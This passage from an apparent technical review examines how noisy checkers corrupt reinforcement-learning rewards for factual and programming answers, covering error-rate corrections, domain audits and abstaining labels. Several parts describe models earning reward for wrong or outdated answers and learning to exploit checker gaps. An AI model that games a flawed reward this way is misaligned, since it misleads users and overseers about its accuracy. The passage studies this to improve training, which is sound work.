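|---|---|---|
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | Factual answers | Binary against continuous rewards |
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Long factual answers | Rewards for detail and relevance as well as accuracy |
| *TruthRL* | Knowledge questions | Reward design and checker quality |
| *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* | Knowledge questions | Rewards for each sentence of reasoning |
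| *Rate or Fate?* | Programming | Random errors |
| *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* | Mathematics | Wrong answer keys |
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics | Corrections for known error rates |
| Zhang | Programming | Natural gaps in tests |

The best evidence on noisy rewards for factual claims is probably a study in Gupta and Joshi's review that used medical rubrics, which list the points a good answer should cover. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited points that the answers didn't deserve grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend under a strong judge. But even with the strong judge, other judges that did not use the rubrics preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of the prompts, so a more accurate judge can't make up for a bad rubric.

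### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If researchers know a and b, they can solve the formula for the true reward,

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b).

On average, the corrected reward equals the reward a perfect checker would give. Applying the correction before GRPO compares the answers has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any constant shift or scale. Cai and colleagues therefore apply it later. They also developed a version that needs only b, which they estimate during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to a second checker. With errors from a real rule-based checker, four models trained with this version scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with uncorrected rewards, averaged over six mathematics tests.

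When the page is wrong, the correction makes the problem worse. In the example of the 38 countries, researchers would estimate the rates from all the claims, getting a = 0.1425 and b = 0.11. The correction would then raise the average reward from 0.95 to 1.08 for the outdated figure and from 0.70 to 0.75 for the correct one, so the gap in favour of the outdated figure would grow from 0.25 to 0.33. Using the rates for this claim alone would give the right values, 0 for the outdated figure and 1 for the correct one, but anyone who knew those rates would already know which figure was correct.

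Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the format of the answer. Their corrections raised the average score from 17.6 to more than 31. But a + b never exceeded 0.65 for any format, so true answers still earned more on average than false ones in every format, and the test can't show that the corrections work when false answers earn more. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tested the version that needs only b on answer keys that repeated the model's own mistakes, according to Gupta and Joshi, and the correction failed even with the true error rates.

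### Auditing by domain

Another approach is to find the subjects where the checker makes mistakes before training on them. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and counted how many passed the weaker tests but failed the stricter ones. Wrong programs later tended to earn more rewards on the tasks with higher counts, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false acceptances.

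An audit of factual claims could work similarly. People would check a sample of verdicts in each domain, such as medicine, recent events or obscure biographies, and estimate a and b for each. Domains where a + b is near or above 1 need a different source or should not provide rewards. The audit would require many checks, because even 100 false claims per domain give only a rough estimate. If a checker accepts 20 of them, the true rate is probably between 12% and 28%. Most domains also need separate samples for facts that have recently changed.

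The audit's standard also has to be right. When Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main experiment that the weaker tests had accepted and the stricter ones had rejected, only about 48% were actually wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the stricter tests. For factual claims, a second search is no better than the first if it returns the same outdated pages, so auditors need records or other primary sources.

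Audits also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi report a checker that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. A model changes during training, so one audit at the start may not be enough. Adding more checkers is no substitute for repeated audits, since the review also reports that nine leading models acting as judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

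### Abstaining labels and dropped claims

A checker could also refuse to judge a claim when the evidence conflicts. Suppose it does this for a share h of the answers about the marriage count, whichever figure they contain, and gives those answers the same neutral reward. The gap in favour of the outdated figure shrinks from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − h). In Xu's tests, models given conflicting evidence still took a side on 21% to 48% of the claims. At those rates, the gap would be between 0.05 and 0.12, so the reward would still favour the wrong answer.

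The size of the neutral reward also affects which claims the model learns to make. VeriScore treats conflicting evidence as a lack of support, so a claim about a disputed fact earns no more than a false one, and the model learns to avoid disputed facts. If the neutral reward is high, the model may learn to fill its answers with disputed claims.

Dropping contested claims from the score has the same weakness, because the model isn't penalized for making them. It is also impossible with a reward like Binary RAR, which gives one verdict on the whole answer. Dropping the whole prompt before training avoids both problems, but the model then gets no signal from that question and keeps its earlier answer, which may be out of date. Many prompts that ask for several facts would also be lost because of one disputed date, and the remaining prompts would teach the model little about how to report a disagreement.

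Both remedies also work only if the checker notices a conflict. If the search had returned only newspaper articles that called the coati a "Brazilian aardvark", the checker would have found no conflict, and a model that repeated the name would have earned the full reward.
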